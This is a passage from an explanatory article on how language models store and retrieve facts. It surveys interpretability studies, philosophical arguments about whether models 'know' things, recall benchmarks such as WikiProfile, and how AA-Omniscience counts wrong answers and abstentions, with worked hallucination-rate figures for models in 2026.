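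The Gates vectors might have distorted the search. When Hochman and colleagues repeated it without them, the main paths hardly changed (5.88 steps in Llama and 7.92 in Qwen). The backup paths had similar lengths but ended later, at layer 17.73 on average in Llama and 20.87 in Qwen, so the measured depth of the backup paths depends on the search method. The search also misses other paths because it always takes the longest jump, so there may be more redundancy than it found.

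A larger uncertainty is whether the models ever use the backup paths in normal operation. The experiment shows that the layers can produce the answer when forced to, but the paths could equally be leftovers from training. The experiment also treats each layer as a unit, so it does not separate the contribution of attention from that of the feed-forward part.

The balance between feed-forward and attention layers seems to vary between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, applied the earlier methods to 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 correctly recalled facts for each. Causal tracing on GPT-type models again pointed to early feed-forward layers. Early attention layers had large effects in Qwen models and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen.

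A second test gave the opposite result. The researchers restored the name's vector but kept one component at its noisy value, to see how much of the recovery depended on that component. They did this for the layer where each component's effect was most concentrated. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, keeping attention noisy reduced the recovery by 8.25%, and keeping the feed-forward part noisy reduced it by 83.55%. In GPT-2 XL, the reductions were 31.32% and 69.52%, which would make GPT-2 XL the model that relies more on attention.

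Choe and colleagues attribute this to the many routes that information can take through attention, which mean that blocking one layer has little effect. Their third test switched off five consecutive layers of attention at once. In most Qwen models, this sharply reduced the number of relevant tokens that the name's vector supported. It did the same in Llama 3.2 3B, while results for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model were inconsistent. These findings are at best suggestive evidence that Qwen models rely more on attention, but they give a stronger reason not to assume that a map of GPT-2 applies to other models.

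### Where the "no fact store" argument fails

The weights don't store facts as separate records that somebody can read, correct or delete individually, like rows in a database. Hundreds of memories contribute to one prediction, several layers must process one name, and a statement and its reverse need separate edits.

A model can also learn every entry in a database without learning which entries don't exist. Wong (2025), in *Paying Attention to Facts*, compares small databases with single attention layers trained on them. One database lists where three people were born and live, and the currencies of Malaysia and Singapore. It has no birthplace for Malaysia, because countries don't have birthplaces. The usual test covers only entries that exist, so it can't show whether a model has learned which ones are missing. Wong's extreme example is a database in which every answer is the same. A model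 that always produces that answer will score perfectly, but will also produce it for a question like "Where is Malaysia born?" Wong suggests adding nonsensical questions to the tests, and perhaps giving models special tokens to indicate that they don't know.

The weights can contain something specific to a fact without holding a separate record of it, as the edit to Pierre Curie shows. The model may also still fetch the fact. Similarly, a JPEG file has no separate entry for each pixel, but for a viewer's purposes it still contains each pixel's colour. The file stores the strengths of a set of wave patterns, and a program adds the patterns together to work out the colour of any pixel.

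A transformer likewise computes "German" from weights adjusted during training on text about Merkel. It brings in nothing from outside, so "looked up" is still the wrong description. But the answer does depend on information about the particular person. When Hochman and colleagues let the main path finish and then replaced the name's vectors with the other person's, the right answer disappeared in more than 99% of cases in both models.

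Calling a right answer "only a likely continuation" does not distinguish knowledge from guesswork, because every output of a language model is a likely continuation, including the wrong ones. To tell them apart, one has to ask what made the continuation likely. In *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda identify attention heads that respond to the relation in a prompt and largely ignore the subject. For "mother tongue", such a head would raise the probabilities of "German", "English" and "French" together, whoever the prompt was about. These heads account for the plausible wrong answers among a model's top candidates. Preliminary results suggest that heads separate relation from subject less cleanly in larger models.

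For Merkel, the model has this general push towards languages and the attributes that its layers have attached to her name. For the invented Doran Velisk, it would have only the general push and the Czech look of the name. The argument fails because it equates answering "German" from something the model had learned about Merkel with answering "Czech" from what it had learned about languages and surnames.

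Nothing in the basic procedure guarantees that an answer has the better kind of support. The studies of Merkel-type prompts don't show how often answers have it, because the researchers deliberately selected facts that the models got right. Measuring this requires behavioural tests on questions chosen without regard to whether the models answer them correctly.

### How much the weights could hold

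Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024 that language models can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. They trained models on synthetic data, which let them calculate exactly how much information there was to learn. Their estimate counts against the practical version of the argument sometimes made, that a file of a few gigabytes could not contain so many facts.

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and picking one item out of V equally likely ones takes log₂ V bits. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the estimate gives

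8 billion × 2 bits = 16 billion bits = 2 gigabytes

This is an eighth the size of the model's file if each parameter takes up 16 bits, but it is still enough to hold a lot of facts. Suppose the model stored three things about each person: a date of birth within a 200-year span (about 73,000 days, or 16.2 bits), a birthplace out of 10,000 towns (13.3 bits) and an occupation out of 1,000 (10 bits). That comes to between 39 and 40 bits per person, so the model would have room for about 400 million people.

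No real model holds a register like that. The calculation ignores the space needed to store the names, and it leaves no room for grammar, arithmetic, programming or anything else a model learns. Real training text also repeats some facts thousands of times and mentions others once, while an experimenter with synthetic data can repeat every fact as often as needed. Two bits per parameter is best read as a ceiling. An 8-billion-parameter model that gets a minor politician's birthplace wrong may have seen the fact too rarely, or have encoded it and failed to recall it, rather than run out of space.

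The estimate also fits a more general result. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, prove that any model storing one of V possible values for each of K keys needs a number of parameters that grows at least in proportion to K × log V. They report that several studies, including Allen-Zhu and Li's, found this minimum rate of growth in trained models. A model could match this rate as facts are added and still need several times the minimum number of parameters.

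This efficiency can be compatible with the backup paths, even though storing every fact twice would waste half the space. A backup path is a second set of layers that can arrive at the answer. It may share layers with the main path and need not contain a complete second copy of the fact. The models that Hochman and colleagues studied may also hold much less than their full capacity. Nobody has measured both capacity and redundancy in the same full-sized model.

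### Models with an explicit lookup table

Every transformer contains one true lookup table, which supplies the starting vector for each token. Each token's row has no labelled fields, but it might still hold facts. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained small one-layer transformers on synthetic facts in which each subject was a single token. The starting vector for each subject became approximately a sum of vectors for its attributes. If Merkel were one token in such a model, its row would combine "German" with a birthplace and an occupation, and the feed-forward layer would only select the attribute needed to answer the question.

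To test this, the researchers froze the feed-forward layer and gave the subjects new vectors suited to a different set of facts. The model answered correctly without further training of that layer, so the facts could not have been stored there. This account rivals the key-value one, but so far mainly for toy models. In a real model, most names take several tokens, so no single row of the embedding table represents the whole name. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that a similar structure may form in the middle layers, which would resemble the attribute-rich vectors that Geva and colleagues found at the end of a name in 2023.

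Copying a row from a table takes much less computation than working out its contents with several layers of weights. Some designs therefore add lookup tables further up the model, including the one in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) by Cheng and colleagues. The appeal of these designs suggests that ordinary models spend part of their computation rebuilding fixed information that a table could supply. This is consistent with the finding that Llama and Qwen needed five to eight steps on average before the facts about a name were available.

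Dugan and colleagues went further by making the fact store replaceable. They built one-layer transformers in which a particular feed-forward layer held a set of facts, then swapped that layer for one holding different facts. The model gave the new facts accurately without retraining, and its prediction error on other text rose by only about 3%. In this small setting, a transformer can have something close to a separate store of facts. Ordinary training does not produce one, because it rewards good predictions whether or not facts are kept apart from everything else.

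An added table lets the model recall facts with less computation, and a replaceable store makes facts easier to change, but neither turns the model into a database. The table returns a vector of trained numbers with no source or date, which the rest of the model still has to turn into words. A table organised by tokens also has a row for each token in "Velisk", so looking them up would return numbers rather than "no record".

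## Testing whether a model knows a fact

A test of how much a model knows needs a rule for what counts as a pass, because a single answer may be right by luck or wrong only because the question was worded awkwardly. Some philosophers also argue that no number of right answers would justify saying that a model "knows" something.

### What counts as knowing

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, imagines someone asking which country lies south of Rwanda. Bob, a person, and BOT, a program built on a language model, both answer "Burundi". Bob understands that somebody wants to know, and could check the answer in a book or ask someone else. BOT's model only computes which words are likely to come next. In Shanahan's view, knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda, just as knowing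 that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" isn't knowledge of any fact. He argues that the model has no access to a world it could check its words against, so its internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to whether the words are true.

Shanahan nonetheless accepts that a model "encodes" or "contains" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does. Shanahan (2024) adds in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that the argument is about how words are used, not what models ultimately are. The words "know" and "believe" are normally used of creatures that can check whether a pot is full of water, which a text-only chatbot cannot do. Less caution is needed as a system gains ways of finding things out, such as a camera or the ability to fetch web pages. By this measure, it is more apt to say that an assistant "knows" something when it has just searched than when it gives a closed-book answer.

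*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) found that the vectors inside three models separated right answers from wrong ones better than the models' output probabilities did. The models' calculations therefore contain information about which answers are right, although this gives the models no contact with the things those answers describe.

Another objection is that most accounts of knowledge require belief. Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* that chatbots have no beliefs in the usual sense, so their output does not work like a witness's testimony. In 2024, researchers at the University of Glasgow went further and described ChatGPT's output as "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without concern for its truth. They apply the label to right answers as well as wrong ones. Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit* replies that this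 misunderstands both the technology and Frankfurt, whose project was moral.

Even if the Glasgow researchers are right, their label does little to help readers decide whether to rely on an answer, because it applies equally to a model that is right 95% of the time and one that is right 5% of the time. Their premise, that a model learns only to produce likely or convincing text, also fits pretraining better than some later training. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that models recalled facts better after a form of training that rewards answers a program can check. A model's answers can depend on the facts even if it has no concern for the truth, just as a thermostat's output depends on the temperature.

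Jacomy and Borra (2024), in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, argue that models know some facts but do not know which ones. They adapt the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief, replacing "belief" with whatever the model asserts and "justified" with consistency. They reason that a model that gives the same answer however the question is worded is unlikely to be right by luck. They asked for the birth dates of 128 people in 32 wordings each, with the randomness of the model's output set as low as possible. GPT-4 gave Steve Jobs's date correctly all 32 times, so by their standard it knew that date.

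GPT-4 was right in 54.4% of all its answers, but in 90.8% when its answers about a person were perfectly consistent. Consistency is therefore good evidence of knowledge, but it does not rule out luck as well as Jacomy and Borra suppose. Falcon-7B, a small open model, was perfectly consistent on 20 people and right about only one of them. By their definition, Falcon-7B counts as knowing that one birthday, though its wrong answers on the other 19 suggest that it was right by luck.

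To test self-knowledge, Jacomy and Borra asked ChatGPT whether it knew for certain when the singer Jon Micah Sumrall was born. Sometimes it claimed to know and gave a wrong date, and sometimes it declined to answer. Most often it suggested that it did not know but gave a date anyway. Jacomy and Borra argue that training cannot fix this, because a model's statements about its knowledge are outputs like any other and will be just as inconsistent. That claim now looks too strong, since GPT-5 correctly dismissed nearly all the invented bacteria in the test by Münch and colleagues. It could hardly have done so without learning something about the limits of its knowledge.

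A purely behavioural standard doesn't require belief or justification. As Jacomy and Borra recount, the computer scientist Allen Newell proposed in 1982 that a system's knowledge is whatever one has to attribute to it to predict its behaviour, assuming that it acts rationally towards its goals. The knowledge doesn't have to be a physical part of the system, so it doesn't matter that a language model lacks a fact store. A narrow test, however, gives credit too easily. The standard also measures something less than human knowledge, as Shanahan would object, but with a wide enough set of questions it does measure how dependably a model gets them right.

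### Encoding and recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) presents a behavioural test that separates two causes of error that a plain accuracy score cannot distinguish. The fact may be missing from the model's weights (an empty shelf), or the weights may contain it but the question fails to bring it out (a lost key).

In the test, a fact connects a subject with an object named later in the same passage. According to one passage, three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The band is the subject and Paterson is the object. The forward question is "Which bassist helped to form Love and Money?" and the reverse question is "Which band did Bobby Paterson form with three former members of Friends Again?"

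The model answers each question eight times, with a random draw each time, and another model grades the responses. The grade for a question q is

g(q) = c / (c + i)

where c is the number of correct responses and i the number of incorrect ones. The model passes the question if g(q) is above 0.5.

A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks that supply the original passage, cut off before the object. In one task it continues the passage, and in the other it answers a question about the missing object. A model knows a fact if it answers all four closed-book questions correctly, two forward and two reverse. In each pair, one question is worded like the passage and the other is worded more naturally.

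Here is how the Love and Money fact might come out, with invented counts:

| Task | Right out of 8, no thinking | Grade | Right out of 8, with thinking | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | 7 | 0.875 | not tested | |
| Forward question, passage wording | 6 | 0.75 | 6 | 0.75 |
| Forward question, natural wording | 5 | 0.625 | 5 | 0.625 |
| Reverse question, passage wording | 2 | 0.25 | 6 | 0.75 |
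| Reverse question, natural wording | 1 | 0.125 | 5 | 0.625 |

Without thinking, this model encodes the fact but does not know it. Someone who asks for the bassist will probably get the right name, but someone who asks for the band will probably get a wrong one and might conclude that the model had never come across Paterson.

"Thinking" here means the model generates intermediate text before its final answer. In the example, this raises both reverse grades above 0.5, so the model recalls the fact with thinking. Calderon and colleagues always test encoding without thinking, because a model might otherwise work out the missing words from other facts.

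The results give every fact one of five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not required |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |

Inference without encoding can mean that the model worked out the answer from other facts or made an educated guess. It can also mean that the two passage tasks missed a fact that the weights contain.

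The formula ignores responses that are only partly right and those in which the model declines to answer. A model that declined seven times and answered correctly once would therefore get a perfect grade of 1. Partly right and declined responses made up less than 5% of the total in this study, so the effect on the results was small, but the formula would give too high a grade to a model that often declines.

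### Results for 13 models

The benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts with ten questions each: the six described above and four multiple-choice versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro drew the facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, choosing objects that were hard to guess and would not change over time. It also wrote the questions and, using Google Search, threw out facts whose questions had more than one possible answer. Calderon and colleagues ran 13 models with and without thinking and collected over 4 million responses. Five of the models had these profiles, in per cent of facts:

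| Model | Encoded | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts in the benchmark, but without thinking they failed to recall roughly 25–33% of all the facts. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but could not recall directly. Recall failures made up most of the remaining errors, including more than 70% of GPT-5.2's.

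Increasing model size improved storage more than recall. Between the 1-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's open model Gemma 3, encoding failures (facts missing from the weights) fell from 85% to 23%, but recall failures (facts stored but not retrieved) rose from 13% to 32%.

Some of the gap between encoding and knowledge comes from the definitions, since a model needs to pass only one of two passage tasks to encode a fact but all four closed-book questions to know it. If a model passed every task with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts but know only 0.9⁴ = 66%, even though the questions were no harder for it than the passage tasks. Real passes are not independent, so this exaggerates the effect, but the strict rule still lowers GPT-5's score considerably. Of the facts it encoded, GPT-5 passed both forward questions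 for 82.9%, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. A person who asks one forward question therefore faces a smaller risk of failure than the headline figure suggests.

### Does completing a passage show that the fact is stored?

The high encoding rates depend on counting a fact as stored when the model completes a passage. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) distinguish knowledge from memorization. A model that reproduces "Paris is the capital of France" may have memorized the sentence, whereas one that knows the fact can use it in other forms. The researchers trained small models on biographies of invented people, then tested them on each person with wordings they had not seen used for that person.

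The passage tasks don't require this. The model gets the opening of a Wikipedia article, typically about 100 words, and can pass by continuing text it has memorized. The weights must still contain something about Bobby Paterson for this to work, so "encoded" is a fair description. But the model has the fact only in a weak sense, which is of little use to people who ask about it without supplying the article's opening.

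A model might also guess the object from clues in the passage. Zucchet and colleagues compare their models with a baseline, the best possible score for a model that knows how common each birthplace or employer is but nothing about individuals. Calderon and colleagues have no such baseline and rely on choosing objects that are hard to guess. Gemma 3 1B's low score suggests that the passages do not simply give the answers away, though a stronger model could make better use of the same clues. Adding passages about invented bands and people would show how often a model can pass by guessing.

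The test also relies heavily on one model, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions, graded the responses, and was one of the models tested. GPT-5 gave the same grade on 98.2% of a sample of 4,160 responses, so a different grader would have changed little, unless the two models make the same mistakes. The researchers checked by hand the 237 facts on which each of four leading models failed at least one question, and removed 43 as faulty. In another sample of 50 difficult facts, they found three errors. Any faulty questions left in the benchmark will tend to make recall look worse than it is, because a model has to pass all four questions to be credited with knowing a fact.

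The largest limitation is that the facts come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in their training text and which covers fairly prominent subjects. The title of a dissertation or the findings of a small study of poetry workshops may appear in only a few documents. An encoding rate of 95% for Wikipedia facts therefore gives no reason to expect a similar rate for facts this obscure. Magnus similarly argues that the reliability of chatbots in general is not a meaningful figure, because it varies with the model, the topic and the wording.

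### Rare facts

Models are less consistent and less accurate about obscure people. Jacomy and Borra found a correlation of 0.72 between how consistently models gave a person's birth date and the logarithm of that person's Wikipedia page views. Studies in 2023 and 2024, including those by Nikhil Kandpal and Alex Mallen and their colleagues, established the same weakness in answering factual questions. Researchers usually attributed it to models having too little capacity to store rare facts.

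Calderon and colleagues could test this explanation because they measured encoding separately from recall. They compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21.3 points. The other leading models showed the same pattern.

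The older explanation, that models fail on rare facts because they haven't stored them, still fits small models. Gemma 3 4B had a much larger encoding gap between popular and rare facts, as one would expect if it lacked capacity or training. As models improved, the main obstacle seems to have shifted from storing rare facts to recalling them. The practical advice for readers is the same, because a model can still give a wrong answer about an obscure person when the right one is stored in its weights. The distinction matters more to developers, who could spend a lot on making a model bigger without fixing its recall.

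### The reversal curse

Lukas Berglund and colleagues named another systematic failure the "reversal curse". Models they trained on statements of the form "A is B" often could not answer when asked about B. Consistent with this, Meng and colleagues needed separate edits to change a fact and its reverse.

In WikiProfile, every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled fewer facts from reverse questions than from forward ones. But when the questions were multiple-choice, reverse questions were easier than forward ones for nine models and about as hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and that only recall fails.

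That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The multiple-choice version of the question about Paterson offers four bands: Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. Once "Love and Money" is in the input, a model can use the forward connection from the band to its bassist. The closed-book question names only the bassist and the former members of Friends Again, so the model has to produce the band's name itself. A model with only a one-way connection could pass the multiple-choice test and fail the closed-book one. The result does show that the weights contain the information linking the two names, so failing a reverse question does not prove that the fact is missing.

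### Learning a fact and learning to retrieve it

Recall seems to work best when a question resembles the text from which the model learned the fact. This is hard to show with ordinary models because nobody outside the developer knows exactly what text they were trained on. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) controlled the training themselves. They invented countries and capitals and trained two copies of a 410-million-parameter model in two stages.

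In the first stage, one copy saw 1,000 facts only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." The other saw the same facts as statements and in four other forms, including a question with its answer and an instruction ("Name the capital of A: B."). In the second stage, both copies had identical training on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements. Jang and colleagues then tested the new facts with eight forms of request. The five below show how far the results varied:

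| Request | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| "The city that is the capital of X is" | 89.5% | 80.1% |

Neither copy had seen any of these forms in training except the plain statement. Both had learned the new capitals equally well, as far as the researchers could measure, yet one copy scored zero on a list item ("- Capital of X:"). Training that copy four times as long on the new statements left the score at zero. A model can therefore fail completely on one kind of request and have near-perfect recall on another.

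The other copy had apparently learned a skill in the first stage that was separate from the facts. Jang and colleagues trained further copies on currencies instead of capitals in the first stage, and these averaged 94.4% accuracy on the two requests ending in a colon. Copies trained in the first stage with every country paired with the wrong capital still averaged 68.1%.

The last few words of the request mattered most. In a related experiment, changing the ending of the list item from a colon to "is" raised accuracy from 0.2% to 81.4%, while adding an unrelated passage before the request did not change which requests worked. The researchers therefore ran the failing list item but replaced the vector just before the answer with the one from the plain statement, and accuracy rose from zero to 96.3%. So the fact was available, but the request had put the model in the wrong state to produce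 it.

These results seem to conflict with those of Calderon and colleagues, who in 104 comparisons found no significant difference between questions worded like the passage and questions worded more naturally. The likely explanation is that commercial models have seen questions in very many forms, so they resemble the copy with the broader first stage. Calderon and colleagues also compared two ordinary ways of asking a question, which is a much smaller change than replacing a sentence with a list item. Even if there is no difference on average, particular facts could still pass in one wording and fail in the other.

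Jang and colleagues used small models and artificial facts in their experiment, though they saw the same broad effect in models from several families. The experiment does not give an error rate for everyday questions, but it shows that a single failed question is poor evidence that a model lacks a fact, and that asking again in a different form is a fairer test.

### Answers a model encodes but never gives

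Gekhman and colleagues tested whether a model lacks a fact if it gives only wrong answers, however often the question is repeated. They used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions of four kinds, such as who someone married or which company made a product. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model, and added the correct answer from their dataset if it was not among the samples.

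They defined knowledge by ranking. For each question, they paired every right answer with every wrong one and calculated

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

If a question has one right answer and four wrong ones, a score that ranks the right answer above three of the wrong ones gives K = 0.75. K measures different things depending on where the scores come from. External scores used only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of the whole answer, or of "True" when the researchers asked whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from a simple classifier that the researchers trained to recognize right answers from the model's internal vectors. If the internal score gives a higher K than every external score, the researchers say the model has hidden knowledge.

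The internal score showed more knowledge in all three models, by a relative average of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. But for 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. An answer that doesn't appear in 1,000 samples likely has a probability below about 0.3%, so for ordinary purposes the model would never give it.

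The classifier learned from about 2,000 other questions with known answers, while the external scores had no such training. The 40% may therefore partly reflect general signs of a plausible answer that the classifier picked up from those examples. The study also covers only four kinds of fact and older, fairly small models.

Calderon and colleagues suggest that this knowledge may seem hidden only because of the questions researchers happened to ask. In another context, such as the original passage, the model might state the fact. The experiment with invented capitals makes this plausible, since a fact that scored zero in one form was almost always available in another. Nobody appears to have tested the two explanations directly by giving the models the matching passages for answers that never came up in 1,000 tries.

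Hidden knowledge does not directly help readers, who see only the model's output, but it could help developers. Gekhman and colleagues used their classifier to pick the best of the sampled answers, which improved accuracy by 12% in relative terms over taking the most probable token at each step. They estimate that accuracy could have improved by a further 40% if the right answers had appeared among the samples.

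### How thinking helps recall

Thinking is obviously useful in mathematics, where one step leads to the next. Its effect on a question like "Where did Oasis play their first show?" is more surprising, because the answer is a single fact (the Boardwalk club in Manchester) that doesn't have to be worked out. Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations for this effect.

In the models trained to think, thinking did more than make the answers more varied. It also made the right answers more consistent. Greater variety alone might turn eight identical wrong answers into six wrong answers and two right ones, without making the model reliable. By contrast, Gemma 3, which has no such training and thought only because it was prompted to, became more likely to get a question right at least once in eight tries but less likely to get it right nearly every time.

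Another possibility is that the model infers the answer from related facts, for instance that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. The remaining explanation is that the intermediate text helps the model recall a fact it has encoded. Thinking recovered 40–65% of encoded facts that the models could not recall directly, but less than 20% of facts they had not encoded. This favours recall but does not rule out inference, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

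Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones, narrowing the gap between them from about 21 points to 12.5. It also reduced GPT-5's disadvantage on reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

Reasoning models do not get the full benefit of reasoning by default when recalling facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* used two collections of trivia and search questions to test four models that already generate thinking text. Explicitly telling them to think step by step still helped, although mathematics and programming questions need no such instruction. Current training apparently teaches models to reason through calculations better than it teaches them to use reasoning to recall facts.

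*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) confirms that thinking lets a model recall answers that were otherwise practically out of reach. This is partly because the model generates related facts, which make the right answer more likely. But when the model invents these facts, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. The researchers improved accuracy by favouring attempts whose intermediate facts were free of such errors. The thinking comes from the same weights as the answer, so a long stretch of it is no sign that the assistant looked anything up, and any facts stated in it need checking like the answer itself.

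## Counting wrong answers and abstentions, and explaining the guesses

A model that cannot recall a fact can guess or decline to answer. If it declines, the reader knows to look elsewhere, but a reader given a wrong answer may not. Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, treats wrong answers and abstentions the same. Suppose two models each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly. Model A gets 43 wrong and declines 7, while model B gets 14 wrong and declines 36. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but model A gives about three times as many wrong answers.

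### How AA-Omniscience counts

AA-Omniscience counts wrong answers and abstentions separately. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks language models, introduced the test in November 2025. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define its hallucination rate as

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The denominator is the number of questions the model did not get right. For model A the rate is 43 / (43 + 7) = 86%, and for model B it is 14 / (14 + 36) = 28%. The test also has a net score, 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions, which runs from −100 to 100.

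| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of answers given | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 43 | 7 | 86% | 46% | 7 |
| Model B | 50 | 14 | 36 | 28% | 22% | 36 |
| Model B after learning 20 more facts | 70 | 14 | 16 | 47% | 17% | 56 |

The hallucination rate means little without the accuracy beside it. Model A's rate is 86%, but 46% of the answers it gives are wrong, and the two figures are easy to confuse. The rate can also rise when a model improves. In the last row, model B correctly answers 20 questions it used to decline and makes no new mistakes, yet its rate goes from 28% to 47% because the formula now divides the same 14 errors by 30 instead of 50. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0% and a net score of 0, which Jackson and colleagues note would have put it fourth among the 36 models they first tested.

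An automated agent writes questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software, and keeps the ones that current models find hard. The models answer without search. The prompt instructs them to answer only if they are confident and states that declining is better than being wrong. Another model grades the answers. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8. The grader would mark "25" as partly right, "28.0" as wrong, and a statement that the model isn't certain as declined. Because the questions are chosen to be hard, the results are useful for comparing models but do not give error rates for everyday questions.

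Earlier reports often gave accuracy alone. On SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, Google DeepMind (2025) reported a rise in accuracy from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Those figures do not show how often either model guessed.

### Results in late 2026

Version 1.1 of the test came out in October 2026. The table below uses three Artificial Analysis sources: *AA-Omniscience v1.1* for the Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 figures, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) for the figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's two Gemini 4 models, and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) for the OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra rate. The word in brackets is the effort setting, which controls how much thinking text a model generates. The sign ≈ marks values calculated from Artificial Analysis' rounded figures. All values except the net score are percentages.

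| Model | Accuracy | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of answers given | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | ≈12 | ≈57 | ≈13 | 67 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | ≈65–79 | ≈12–21 | 59 | ≈14–24 | ≈44–67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | ≈5 | 11 | ≈7 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | ≈65 | ≈17 | 50 | ≈21 | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | ≈2 | 4 | ≈4 | 46 |

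GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second to Fable 5.2 in accuracy. Its score is somewhere between those of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, so its row shows ranges.

Fable 5.2 recalls the most facts and has the highest net score, although it guesses on more than half of the questions it does not get right (between 51% and 63%, allowing for rounding). There are few such questions, so it is wrong on about 12 in 100. Gemini 4 Carbon is wrong on about 5 in 100 but gets 21 fewer right. Someone who can check the answers would probably prefer Fable 5.2, but one of the Gemini models, which decline far more often, might be better for someone who will act on the answers unchecked.

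On the first version of the test, in November 2025, the best net score was 4.8 and only three models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that most models answer correctly, which lowered most models' scores. A net score of 67 on the harder set is therefore a large improvement. There is little sign that models score well because they memorised the published questions. Across 86 models, the average net score on those questions differed by 0.2 points from the average on the unpublished ones.

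### Why reported rates range from 4% to 94%

News reports and blogs sometimes quote these rates without giving the test version or the effort setting. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, November 2026) reported that Carbon hallucinates 4.2% of the time on factual questions. The figure is sound, since it matches the 4% that Artificial Analysis lists for Carbon at medium effort. The 11% in the table above is for high effort.

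The description is wrong, however, because 4.2% is a share of the questions that Carbon did not answer correctly. Voss also puts Carbon among the models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly, which leaves at most 55 in 100. Since 4.2% of 55 is 2.3, Carbon at medium effort answered at most about 2 questions in 100 wrongly.

A June 2026 blog post, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way*, reported much higher rates of 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but 28% for GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). The blog explains the measure correctly, and its figure for GPT-5.5 agrees with the results that Artificial Analysis published at the time. At its highest effort setting, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20. Of every 100 questions, it therefore failed to get 43 right and gave wrong answers to 37 of those, and 37/43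 is 86%.

The blog's figure of 48% for Claude Fable 5 is less certain, because The Decoder reported 55% and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 63.6% in September. A different effort setting or a later re-test could explain the differences.

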